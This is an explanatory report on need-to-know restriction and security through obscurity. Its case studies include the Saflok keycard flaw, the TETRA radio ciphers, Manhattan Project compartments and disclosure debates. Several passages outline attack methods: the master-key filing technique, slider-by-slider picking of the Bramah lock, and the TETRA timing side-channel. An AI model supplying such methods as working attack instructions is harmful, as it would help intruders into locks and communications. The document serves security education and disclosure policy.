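# Need-to-know restriction and security through obscurity: when limiting who knows a weakness protects it

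## Need-to-know and security through obscurity defined

Need-to-know and security through obscurity are two ways of protecting something by limiting what people know about it. Under need-to-know, which comes from military intelligence, a person gets information only if a specific task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it is weak, as the main or only protection. Engineers mostly use the phrase as a criticism. Both ideas come up whenever somebody discovers dangerous information, such as a flaw in popular software or a way past an AI model's safeguards, and has to decide whom to tell.

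### A flaw in three million hotel locks

In September 2022, Lennert Wouters, Ian Carroll and several other security researchers told the Swiss lock maker dormakaba that they could open any room in a hotel that used its Saflok keycard locks. The locks were on about three million doors in 131 countries, according to the WIRED report that Schneier (2024) quotes in *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks*.

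Wouters and Carroll (2024) explained at the hacking conference DEF CON that dormakaba had designed two parts of the system itself. A key derivation function computed the access keys that guard the data on a card, and an encryption algorithm scrambled the data. According to the flaw's public record at Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29916* (2024), the function's only input was the card's UID, a serial number that any card reader can pick up. So anyone who learned the function could compute the keys to any card. The researchers worked out both parts by reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to understand its design. They then needed one card from a hotel, even an expired one, to make two forged cards. The first rewrites some of the lock's data, and the second opens the door, including the deadbolt.

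A weakness, also called a vulnerability in software, is any property of a system that an attacker can use. In the hotel-lock case, it was the predictable keys. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a weakness to cause an effect, here the pair of forged cards. A patch is a change that removes the weakness, in this case new software for the locks and the front desk. A zero-day is a weakness that the people who could fix it don't yet know about, or for which no fix exists. Hotels began upgrading in November 2023, according to *Security Vulnerability Allows Intruders to Unlock Hotel Rooms Using Forged Keycards*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*. If no fix existed before then, the flaw stayed a zero-day for some fourteen months after dormakaba heard about it.

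During those months the researchers met the company at least 14 times, and they said nothing in public until March 2024. The knowledge went to people who needed it for their work, first the maker's engineers and then the hotels and the technicians who had to visit the doors.

If the researchers had kept the discovery to themselves, or if dormakaba had thanked them and filed the report away, a hotel guest in early 2023 would have noticed no difference. The flaw would still have been secret, and every door would still have opened to a forged card. But secrecy would have been the only protection, whereas in reality it covered people's work on a repair. The situation before 2022 was fairly similar to this hypothetical one. According to Wouters and Carroll, some long-serving hotel locks had never had public scrutiny from researchers.

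### Clearances, compartments and lists

In the United States government, need-to-know is formally a case-by-case decision. NIST's official glossary entry, *need-to-know*, defines it as a determination that a prospective recipient requires specific classified information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. Under a second definition in the same entry, an authorised holder of the information makes that determination. Throughout this report, a holder is a person or organisation that knows the restricted information.

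Need-to-know differs from a clearance, which is a standing authority to see secrets up to a certain level. A clearance alone does not give access to any secret, though people often confuse the two. Military.com's *Glossary of Security Clearance Terms* defines a clearance as permitting access for an employee who also has a need-to-know. A general with the highest clearance is not entitled to see the plans of an operation in which he plays no part.

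A compartment is a named body of information with its own list of people allowed to see it. Simson Garfinkel and Gene Spafford's handbook *Practical UNIX & Internet Security* gives the reason for dividing information this way in its section *The Problem with Security Through Obscurity*, which discusses both need-to-know and security through obscurity. Suppose three facts are each harmless alone but together reveal something damaging. If no one has access to more than two of them, no single person can draw the conclusion or sell it.

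Least privilege limits powers in the way that need-to-know limits knowledge, giving each user and program only the permissions its work requires. The boundary between the two is blurry in practice. *Need To Know*, an entry in the reference wiki CIPedia, extends the term to processes and systems as well as people, and to capabilities as well as information. In the hotel, least privilege means that a cleaner's card opens only one floor, while need-to-know means that the cleaner isn't told how the lock computes its keys.

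### What obscurity relies on

Nobody is sure who coined "security through obscurity". The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, gives two accounts. In one, the phrase arose in an online campaign to make the computer maker HP/Apollo fix holes in its operating system. In the other, users of a system called ITS coined it earlier, partly as a joke about their own poor documentation.

Need-to-know is a procedure for controlling who holds information, so someone has to decide who the holders are. Security through obscurity is a dependence on other people's ignorance. It requires no such decision, and a company can depend on it without knowing who is ignorant. An old security FAQ, *What is "security through obscurity"*, treats the two ideas as one, probably because both keep people from knowing something. It claims that the basis of security through obscurity has always been running a system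 on a "need to know" basis, since a person who doesn't know how to do harm isn't dangerous.

Garfinkel and Spafford describe what happens when managers confuse need-to-know with security through obscurity. In their example, managers lock away the system manuals so that users won't learn commands they could abuse. A determined attacker gets the same manuals from another site, a university or a bookshop. Meanwhile, honest users work less efficiently, and hardly anyone on the staff knows enough to recognise abuse when it happens. Garfinkel and Spafford also object to keeping bugs secret, because if nobody may mention a bug, nobody monitors it and probably nobody patches it.

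They conclude that need-to-know is usually the wrong rule for running computers. A page later, however, they advise anyone who finds a hole in widely distributed software to report it quietly to the vendor and to an incident-response team, because publishing it endangers everyone who can't yet apply a fix. They call this prudence, not secrecy, but it still looks like need-to-know with a well-chosen list of people to tell. They object to lists that leave out the people who could act.

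Spafford later softened the slogan he had helped to spread. In *Security Through Obscurity*, a post for CERIAS, his research centre at Purdue University, he argued that obscurity does provide some security, because it increases the attacker's work and may force the attacker into probing that defenders can notice. He wrote that most systems contain flaws that no attacker has found, and that this ignorance protects the systems for the time being. But he objected to owners trying to keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Little or nothing remains of that kind of security once the secret is out.

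### Secrets an owner can change, and secrets an owner can't

Passwords are hard to classify. A system that uses them depends on attackers not knowing something, and in the CERIAS post Spafford counts them as a kind of obscurity. The handbook says they aren't, since people design passwords to be secret and should change them routinely. The handbook has the better argument, because the owner of a stolen password can quickly replace it, which makes the thief's knowledge worthless.

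Fixing Dormakaba's locks took more than a new key derivation function. Each lock needed a software update or a replacement, and hotels had to reissue every keycard and upgrade the front-desk software and the machines that write the cards. Some hotels also had lifts, car parks and payment systems connected to the locks' system. By March 2024, four months after the first upgrades, 36 percent of the locks had been updated or replaced. Lee Odess, an access-control analyst, told Security Management that the hotel staff responsible often work on a seven-year technology cycle. Schneier guessed that the flaw is permanent in many of the locks.

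Sometimes the owner of a device cannot repair it. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) describes a flaw in a small hardware device for logging in to accounts. A well-equipped attacker who gets hold of the device can extract its private key. Swissbit learned of the flaw in September 2024 and patched it in October, but the patch helps only new devices because the company cannot update those it has already sold. Putting a new key on an old device doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker could extract that key too.

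The computer scientist Ed Felten raised another difference in a comment under Spafford's post. The owner of a random key can calculate the odds that someone will guess it, and so can decide whether to accept the risk. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one will need to try half of them on average. Nobody can calculate the chance that an attacker will work out a secret design, because it depends on who gets curious, what tools they have and whether a disgruntled employee talks. An owner who relies on a hidden design therefore has to guess the risk. Kerckhoffs's principle turns this difference into a design rule by stating that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

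### When a list turns into obscurity

Even a well-kept need-to-know list can amount to security through obscurity. In *Security through obscurity*, the cryptology researcher Ross Patel (2005) describes a firm that puts a file server on its network without a password and gives the address only to staff with a need to know. The list is the server's only defence, and anyone with a port scanner (a program that checks a network for machines that answer) can find the server and get in within an afternoon. If the server also had a password, the list would be harmless and perhaps a little useful.

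Limiting a secret to a list of people becomes security through obscurity when secrecy is the only protection and outsiders can learn the secret without asking anyone on the list. Both conditions must hold. The date of a military attack may have no protection except secrecy, but it fails the second condition because the enemy can't buy a copy of it. The commander can also change the date.

TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces, armies, railways and power grids, met both conditions for about a quarter of a century. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the 1990s and showed its encryption algorithms only to radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement. The journalist Kim Zetter reports this in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, in which she questioned Brian Murgatroyd, who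 chaired the responsible committee. Three researchers from the Dutch firm Midnight Blue then bought a Motorola radio online and extracted the algorithms from it, which Zetter describes in *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* as bypassing the restriction.

One algorithm, TEA1, had an advertised key of 80 bits, but a hidden step cut it to 32. The researchers cracked it in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. If 32 bits took a full minute, the same laptop would need more than 500 million years to run through 80, because each of the 48 extra bits doubles the number of keys. ETSI rejects the word "backdoor" and says that export rules required the weaker key. Either way, the customers could not do Felten's calculation, because they had the wrong key length and only people on the list knew the right one.

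Pipeline and power grid operators who used TEA1 needed to know this about as much as anyone could. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that the radio vendors knew of the reduction and could have told their customers how to compensate. Murgatroyd conceded that customers have difficulty judging security when the algorithm is private.

In his defence, he also said that the algorithms protect only up to a certain level and that users with more to lose should add their own measures, as users in Britain do by putting end-to-end encryption on top of a stronger algorithm, TEA2. That is a fair point. The secrecy of the algorithm is one of several layers for the British users, and losing it would be a nuisance. But a pipeline operator with only TEA1 had almost no other protection. The same kind of list, run by the same committee, was therefore sensible caution for the British users but security through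 obscurity for the pipeline operator. In November 2023 ETSI (2023) announced that its members had decided to make the TETRA algorithms public.

### Three questions

Calling a restriction "need-to-know" or "obscurity" therefore does little to show whether it protects a weakness. In most cases, that depends on who already knows about the weakness, who will soon find out, and who can repair it.

It is hard to establish who already knows about a weakness. Dormakaba said it was unaware of any reported break-in that used the Saflok flaw. But the researchers warned that the flaw could make a lock's entry records show the wrong card or staff member, so a hotel might have had such a break-in and blamed an employee. Murgatroyd likewise said there was no evidence of attacks on TETRA, but he agreed with Zetter that an intelligence agency wouldn't announce one.

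Who will soon find out about a weakness depends on how many people can get at the product and have a reason to examine it. Researchers were already studying hotel locks before anyone took a Saflok apart, and had presented attacks on Onity's locks in 2012 and VingCard's in 2018. Publication lets more people learn about the weakness. Holland recounts in *DEF CON 33* that by August 2025 students from Michigan Tech were running a booth at DEF CON that showed visitors how to turn a guest card into a master key for the whole building.

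Guests can do little except put the chain on. They can't see whether a lock has been patched, as the researchers noted in Neowin's *Three million Saflok locks can be opened by crooks*. Dormakaba could write the new software, but only the hotels, spread across 13,000 properties, could get it installed in the locks. Each property that was told why it should pay for a technician then also knew about the weakness.

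## The case for restricting who knows

Someone who runs a classified system would see 13,000 hotels as 13,000 places from which a secret can leak. A spy service can bribe people who know the secret, trick them into talking or break into their computers, so each additional person who knows it is another target. Someone who never learned the secret can't reveal it, even under interrogation.

Restriction also limits the loss from each betrayal. If a ministry with 1,000 staff and 20 secret projects lets everyone read everything, one traitor gives away all 20. If it splits its staff into teams of 50 and shows each team only its own project, the same traitor gives away one, even if the ministry is no better at spotting traitors. When a paper leaks, investigators have 50 suspects instead of 1,000, and knowing this probably deters some staff from leaking.

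In real ministries, directors, security officers and computer administrators see into many projects at once. Even so, an owner has another reason to begin with a short list, because it's possible to tell more people later but not to make anyone forget.

### From eligibility to removal

In the United States, the main classification rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees government secrecy, announced a reform of the appeals process. Its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) cites the order as the source of the rules.

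Before anyone can ask for access, an authorised official has to classify the information. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could cause. Information is Confidential if the likely result is damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt should leave the information unclassified or choose the lower level.

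A new employee then goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Eligibility.** The agency first establishes that the job requires access to secrets at all. The agency head, or a delegate, then decides whether the person is eligible, normally after a background investigation.
2. **Non-disclosure agreement.** The employee signs a promise of secrecy and receives training on how to protect the information and on the penalties for failing to.
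3. **Need-to-know decision.** Someone decides that the employee's official work requires "access to specific classified information".
4. **Admission to a compartment.** For some secrets the employee also has to join a separate list.
5. **Logging.** The agency keeps track of who receives what.
6. **Removal.** Access ends when the job does, or earlier if the employee breaks the rules.

The word "specific" matters in the third step. An older order, *Access to Classified Information* (Federal Register, 1995), distinguishes a need for access to a whole level, such as Secret, from need-to-know, which concerns particular information. Under that order, the authorised holder who decides on need-to-know can be a colleague at the next desk, who may find it awkward to refuse. The 2009 definition is vaguer about who decides, and requires only that the decision take place within the executive branch under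 official directives.

Rank alone doesn't exempt anyone from the need-to-know requirement. Even a former president needs a waiver, and the agency must first determine in writing that the access is consistent with national security. For former senior officials appointed by a president, the waiver covers only papers they wrote, reviewed, signed or received while in office.

The order's version of a compartment is the special access program. Only a handful of top officials may create one, and they must normally find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual rules for its classification level are not enough to protect it. They must keep the number of programs to an absolute minimum and the number of people in each reasonably small. They must also review every program once a year. For the most sensitive programs, an agency may limit access within ISOO to the ISOO director.

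The order covers logging in less detail. It directs agencies to keep unauthorised people out of their computer systems and to update their regular distribution lists at least once a year. But producing a short list of suspects depends on good records. Investigators can use a membership list to see who could have opened a document, but they need a log to see who did. Garfinkel and Spafford warn in *The Problem with Security Through Obscurity* that an organisation that restricts auditing and monitoring to preserve a secret may be unable to tell whether the secret has already escaped.

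Removal is the weakest step, because a departing employee keeps the knowledge. The order forbids departing employees to take classified papers or to have papers declassified for that purpose. The agency has to rely on the signed agreement and the fear of prosecution to protect what they remember.

### An admiral who can't read the file

In the early 1970s, the military faced the problem of users with different clearances sharing the same computer. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the research organisation MITRE, expressed the paper procedure mathematically. In their model, every running program has a level and a set of "needs-to-know categories", which are the compartments open to the user it runs for. Every file also has a level and a set of categories. A security compromise is any access by someone who lacks either the right clearance or the need-to-know.

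In their notation, *f₁* is the level of the reader *s* and *f₂* the level of the document *o*, while *f₃* and *f₄* are the reader's and the document's sets of compartments. The rule for reading that carries their names is then:

*f₁(s) ≥ f₂(o)* and *f₃(s) ⊇ f₄(o)*

The reader's level must be at least the document's, and the reader's compartments must include all of the document's.

Suppose an admiral has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to two compartments, SONAR and ARCTIC. She asks for a report on submarine noise, which is only Secret but draws on both SONAR and ENGINES.

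| | Level | Compartments | May read the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | Secret | SONAR, ENGINES | |
| Admiral | Top Secret | SONAR, ARCTIC | No, because she lacks ENGINES |
| Lieutenant | Secret | SONAR, ENGINES | Yes |

The computer gives the lieutenant access to the report but denies it to the admiral, because her extra clearance doesn't make up for the compartment she lacks. She could read the rest if somebody removed the engine data.

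The rule also protects combinations of facts, because a paper that joins facts from three compartments is open only to people who belong to all three. The 2009 order applies similar reasoning to unclassified facts. It allows officials to classify a collection of them if together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

A rule about reading isn't enough, though, because the lieutenant could open the report and paste its contents into a file that the whole fleet can read, or a malicious program could do so while he works. The full model therefore also restricts copying. In *Bell-LaPadula Model*, a set of study notes on operating systems, Lukas summarises the principle that information may stay at the same label or move to a more restrictive one, but never to a less restrictive one.

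Bell and LaPadula wanted to be certain that a system was secure. This was possible because they considered only what happens inside the computer, which they described as just one part of a total system. Their rule can guarantee that the computer follows the list of authorised people, but a person has to write that list. If a spy is on it, everything the spy reads counts as authorised under the model.

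### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is probably the most famous use of compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from 1942, called compartments the heart of security in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). His rule was that each person should know everything needed for the job and nothing else. He wanted to keep the work from Germany and, as far as possible, from the Soviet Union, and to make the bomb's first use a surprise. He also thought the rule made people more efficient, because they concentrated on their own tasks instead of satisfying their curiosity. The project's worst leaks still came from people who were authorised to know what they leaked.

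Groves applied the rule to more than 100,000 workers. Most of the operators who adjusted the dials of uranium-separating machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what the uranium was for only when they heard the news of Hiroshima. Some powerful people did not know either. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began asking about the project in 1943, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop the inquiry. Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

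The secrecy seems to have worked against Germany. Britain was holding ten captured German scientists in a bugged country house, Farm Hall, when the radio announced the bombing of Hiroshima, and the recordings show that several of them at first refused to believe it. It is hard to know how much compartmentalization contributed. The German scientists had largely given up on producing a bomb during the war, so the secret may have been easy to keep because Germany wasn't looking for it.

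The Soviet Union was looking for information about the American atomic bombs and got it from two spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed them. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, worked in the theoretical division. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and of implosion, the method of setting it off by squeezing the plutonium with explosives. Theodore Hall, who arrived from Harvard at 18, worked on implosion experiments and passed on information about the same design. As far as anyone knows, neither man knew the other was a spy. The Soviets could therefore check one account against the other, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

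A stricter need-to-know rule at Los Alamos would still have given Fuchs the physics of implosion, the main secret lost, because implosion was his job. Defenders of compartments can point out that the laboratory had relaxed them. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves to let the scientists talk fairly freely inside the fence and hold a regular colloquium, because he thought they would solve problems faster. This probably made spying easier, but the mistake behind the main loss was clearing Fuchs for access at all. British officials vouched for him despite his communist past, and the Americans accepted their word.

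The compartments were better at limiting what other spies could reveal. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, also passed information to the Soviets, but his rough sketches of moulds for the explosives were worth much less than Fuchs's account of how the whole bomb worked.

They also helped investigators, although too late. In 1949 American codebreakers reading old Soviet telegrams found material from a paper by the British mission, and the author turned out to be Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950, months after the Soviet test. The same telegrams exposed Hall, but he was never charged because the FBI had little other evidence and using the telegrams in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them.

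Groves's rule also created a safety risk. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing they could accidentally start a chain reaction. Officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons, which makes a much smaller amount dangerous when it is wet. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the plant changed its procedures. Those who decided who needed to know hadn't understood the work well enough to see that the people handling the uranium did.

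### "Need to share"

In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission described the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale. The CIA knew by January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect, had a visa for the United States. That March it received word that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Both men were on the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11, 2001. The FBI, which could have looked for them in Los Angeles, didn't begin a search until late August 2001. Even then, an FBI analyst told an experienced criminal investigator that he couldn't join the search because of rules separating intelligence from criminal cases. The Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules and that everyone involved was confused about them.

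The Commission objected that need-to-know depends on predicting who will need a piece of information. Someone who holds a fact can judge whether a colleague needs it for a known task. But an analyst trying to discover a plot doesn't yet know which facts matter, and can't request a document without knowing it exists. The Commission therefore wanted agencies to replace need-to-know with "need to share", and to reward officials for sharing information as well as punish them for leaking it.

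This objection is serious, and the 2009 order makes some allowance for it. Agencies must make classified information as accessible as possible to everyone who is eligible, has signed the required agreement and has a need-to-know. An agency may now pass another agency's secret to a third without asking the originating agency, unless that agency has marked the secret as requiring its consent. Documents older than the order still require that consent by default. In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head may share classified information with people who have no clearance, but must keep both the number of people and the amount of information small.

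Defenders of need-to-know reply by citing the leaks from shared networks. After 2001 the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on a network that the military used for information classified up to Secret. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks. One cable came from the embassy in Iceland and had little to do with her work on Iraqi militias. Investigators found her because a hacker she had confided in online reported her, not because they had a short list of suspects to check.

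The government responded with tighter monitoring. An executive order of October 2011 required agencies to appoint a senior official to oversee how classified information was shared and protected, and to set up programmes to detect insider threats, as Defense Daily reported. Yet from 2022 Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to a chat group on Discord. His supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but he kept his access until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general later found that people in his unit had confused access to a classified system with need-to-know.

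That finding suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Manning and Teixeira had both passed the eligibility step and signed the agreement, but nobody had decided that they needed most of what they took. Their access to the network took the place of that decision. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, the system checked the level but mostly did not check the compartments.

The Commission had recommended a different kind of sharing. Agencies would separate the content of a report from the details of its source, circulate the content widely, and make people request the source details through a system that logged each request. An analyst could then learn that a suspect had entered the country without learning who had told the CIA. Under this system, an investigator can find the two hijackers, and an analyst who downloads a quarter of a million cables triggers an alert. The leaks of 2010 and 2023 are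 therefore better evidence for logging and real need-to-know decisions than for restoring the barriers to sharing that existed in 2001.

Governments keep so many secrets that it is difficult to decide who needs to know each one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports 58,501 original decisions to classify something in 2017, the last year for which ISOO published figures. There were also 49 million derivative decisions, in which a person writing a new document carries over the secrecy of an old one. No one can weigh individual requests for that many documents, so agencies are probably tempted to grant access by clearance alone.

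The usual ways of correcting overclassification are slow. Holders of classified information can challenge its classification, and members of the public can ask for a review, but the panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. According to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), over half were there because an agency had missed a deadline. Advocates of need-to-know should find this as worrying as their opponents do, since restricting too much leaves less attention for the secrets that matter.

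### Secrets that begin with their owner

The doctrine fits information that its owner created, such as the date of an attack, which the enemy has to guess or get from someone who knows it. The Obama administration's order likewise lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had somebody produce it or otherwise controls it.

The order allows officials to classify information about vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security. The government can therefore keep its own report about a flaw secret, put the report in a compartment to further limit who can read it, and punish an employee who leaks it. But it can't control who discovers the flaw if the same product is on sale to everyone. A researcher in another country could buy a copy and find the flaw without any leak, and would not be a suspect in a leak investigation.

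The atomic bomb project involved both decisions that the American government could keep secret and facts of nature that others could discover. The government chose the target and date of the first attack, and compartmentalization could protect them until the day. But German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists in several countries had quickly seen that it might make a weapon. The spies Fuchs and Hall saved the Soviets time, but Soviet physicists could have worked out a bomb without them, and after Hiroshima they knew that one would work.

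A flaw in a widely sold lock is more like nuclear fission than the date of an attack, because outsiders can discover it on their own. Need-to-know restriction can still delay the spread of the knowledge and prevent a careless holder from giving out a finished exploit. The value of the delay depends on how soon someone else finds the flaw, and limiting how many people are told does not change that.

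## The case for open design and publication

In the summer of 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs found flaws of this kind in two of Britain's most respected locks, and he explained to anyone who asked how he had opened them. He was in London for the Great Exhibition, an international show of industry. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on the iron door of a Westminster vault in 25 minutes. He then accepted a challenge from the lockmaker Bramah, which had for many years offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick the padlock in its shop window. He picked it after 51 hours of work over 16 days.

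Bramah relied on the number of possible combinations to keep his padlock secure. It had 18 sliders, and each had to sit at the right depth before the lock would turn. Hobbs worked out the depth of each slider separately. He kept a light turning force on the lock, which made some sliders stick more than others, felt for the right depth of each one and recorded it on a strip of brass. If each slider had ten possible depths, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations, but someone who could test the sliders one at a time would need at most 180 tries.

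In their *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and the writer George Dodd rejected the common belief that such explanations taught burglars their trade. They wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than any book could teach them, while honest owners suffered from not knowing. The treatise compares the case to newspaper reports on watered milk, from which milkmen learned nothing new but their customers learned to check.

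The history of the Bramah lock partly supports this. Decades before Hobbs picked the lock, someone advertised in the newspapers that he would pick Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys. Within days or weeks, a Bramah employee named Russell added false notches to the sliders to mislead pickers. An article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* then explained the picking method, some twenty years before Hobbs used it. But the advertisement shows only that one outsider knew how to pick the lock. In *A Treatise on Fire & Thief-Proof Depositories and Locks and Keys*, the safe maker George Price wrote that, luckily for the owners of strongboxes, very few people had known of the method, and he complained that Hobbs had taught it to every lock-picker in England.

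The makers' response is better evidence for publicity. The encyclopaedia article had attracted little attention, but after Hobbs's public success, Chubb added teeth and notches that blocked his method, and Bramah told the treatise's publisher that it had corrected several defects, including a keyhole three times too large. These changes did not help people who already had the old locks.

The exhibition's jury doubted that a lock was insecure just because someone had picked it under conditions a burglar would hardly ever get. That defence is reasonable for the Bramah padlock, which took 16 days to pick, but weak for a vault door that took 25 minutes.

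### What Kerckhoffs's principle requires

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher used by armies that sent orders by telegraph. The second is that the cipher should not need to be secret, so that an enemy could steal it "without causing trouble", as translated in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023). The third is that keys should be easy to remember and to change. If a cipher meets both requirements, an army that loses a cipher machine in a retreat can recover by issuing new keys.

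To analyse ciphers mathematically, the American mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), that the enemy knows the system but not the key. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because the owner of any system must expect enemies to find out how it works.

Shannon also considered an enemy who doesn't know the system, and treated the choice of system as an extra part of the key. If the enemy thinks a message could come from any of eight equally likely ciphers, hiding the choice adds three bits of uncertainty, since 2³ = 8. Making the key three bits longer would add as much, and a key is easier to replace than a design that every user shares.

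Saltzer and Schroeder turned the idea into a rule for computers, called open design, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They write, in a passage quoted in Adam Shostack's blog post *Friday Star Wars*, that the design should not be secret and that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough.

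Kerckhoffs required only that security not depend on the secrecy of the design; the owner may still keep the design secret. An army can choose a cipher that would remain secure if published and still lock the manual in a safe. Shannon's analysis first appeared in a confidential report.

Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't settle whether to publish a flaw. By its standard, dormakaba should have designed the Saflok hotel lock differently, but that didn't help Wouters and Carroll decide what to do in September 2022, when no fix was available. A system that satisfies the principle loses little when its details come out, but a flaw is often a place where the system doesn't satisfy it, so publishing the flaw can do harm until somebody repairs it.

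Kerckhoffs wanted knowledge of attacks to spread, at least within the army. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* quotes his view that officers would keep making blunders with good ciphers until they learned to break them. Telling one's own officers is a much narrower disclosure than telling everyone, so people who favour publishing flaws need a further argument.

### Full disclosure

That argument came largely from people who ran computers. In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw would often report it to CERT, an incident-response team at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT told the makers of the affected products and did not publicize the flaw until they had a fix. Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, became the main forum for people who preferred full disclosure (publishing the details of a weakness to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists).

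Jim Littlefield (1994) wrote in a Bugtraq thread called *Security through obscurity, etc.* that under CERT's system, administrators heard nothing about a bug until an intruder used it against them or CERT announced a fix months or years later. He preferred the practice of 8lgm, a group that published the bugs it found. After an 8lgm announcement he had to rush to switch off the faulty program or work around it, but he at least knew whether his machines were vulnerable.

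Bellovin and Bush (2002) also argued, in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, that keeping flaws secret can leave defenders less informed than attackers. Some hackers gain status by passing on flaws, so the knowledge spreads quickly among them. When security professionals keep quiet, the people who could devise a defence may be the last to hear. Bellovin himself had found a way to break into computers by abusing the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and held back his paper on it for several years. He and Bush thought that attackers had learned of such problems long before most defenders, and that the silence had probably delayed better protection.

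In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier (2004) wrote that before researchers routinely published bugs, software companies denied that the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them, and customers bought the products anyway because they didn't know any better. Economists later tested the claim that publication speeds up repair.

Littlefield's point is hard to dispute when users can do something useful before a fix arrives. An administrator can switch off a vulnerable program for a week, but a hotel has to keep using its door locks. The claim that attackers already know about a weakness is weaker, because attackers differ in ability. Schneier conceded that secrecy keeps "dumb" terrorists, meaning those who couldn't find a weakness on their own, from learning about it. If most attackers are like that, publication could enable many more attackers than it stops.

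### A master key made with a file

In late 2002 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, published a method for making the master key to an office building. *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003) reports that the method required one ordinary key, access to the lock it opened, a few blank keys and a metal file.

A lock with a master key has pins that work at two heights, one for the ordinary key and one for the master. The attacker copies the ordinary key but leaves one position uncut, then files it down a step at a time, trying the lock after each step. If the lock opens at a height that doesn't match the ordinary key, that height is the master's. Six positions with seven heights each allow 117,649 possible keys, but because the attacker solves one position at a time, as Hobbs did, the method takes at most 36 tries and six blanks.

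Locksmiths sent Blaze angry emails calling him irresponsible. Fisher reports that locksmiths and criminals had known the method for decades. Blaze wrote that, from what people had told him, the trade had known it for over a century, had used it to replace lost master keys for paying customers, and had never warned anyone. This is hearsay and doesn't show how many thieves knew. But the locksmiths' complaint that he had revealed a trade secret supports his claim that they knew the method and kept it to themselves.

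Building owners could have acted on the warning. An owner can take a room with valuable contents off the master key by changing only one lock, but has little reason to do so without knowing about the method.

Fisher's article also includes a case that is much harder for advocates of full disclosure to defend. David Litchfield, the co-founder of a British security company, published sample exploit code with his warning about a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. The creator of the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in January 2003, used that code as a template. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it.

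Litchfield asked publicly whether releasing exploit code did more harm than good. After receiving hundreds of messages of support, he decided to continue because he thought defenders would otherwise always be a step behind. The people who wrote to him were presumably more interested in security than the average database owner. His case also suggests a compromise that Littlefield's argument would allow, which is to tell users enough to recognise and avoid a weakness without publishing a program that exploits it.

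### The secret radio ciphers

The TETRA radio ciphers are a better-documented test of the argument for openness. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, describe how ETSI, the standards body, restricted access to them. It approved only "bona fide" manufacturers, kept a register of them, restricted copying and required their products to resist reverse engineering. For TEA2, the cipher for European emergency services, even companies that repaired or destroyed the radios needed a licence.

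But the secret was also inside millions of radios that ETSI's members sold. Meijer and his colleagues began their project in January 2021, with funding from the Dutch non-profit NLnet, and contacted the Dutch government's cyber security centre that December, according to Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST*. The Motorola radio they chose kept its cipher in an encrypted module that only a protected part of the chip could decrypt. They used a flaw in the radio's command interface to take control of the main processor, and then took control of a second processor that handled the signal.

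From there they fed data to the chip and timed how long the chip took to decrypt it. They made certain decryptions slightly slower by removing parts of a lookup table from the chip's fast memory. They used the delays to work out the key that protected the module.

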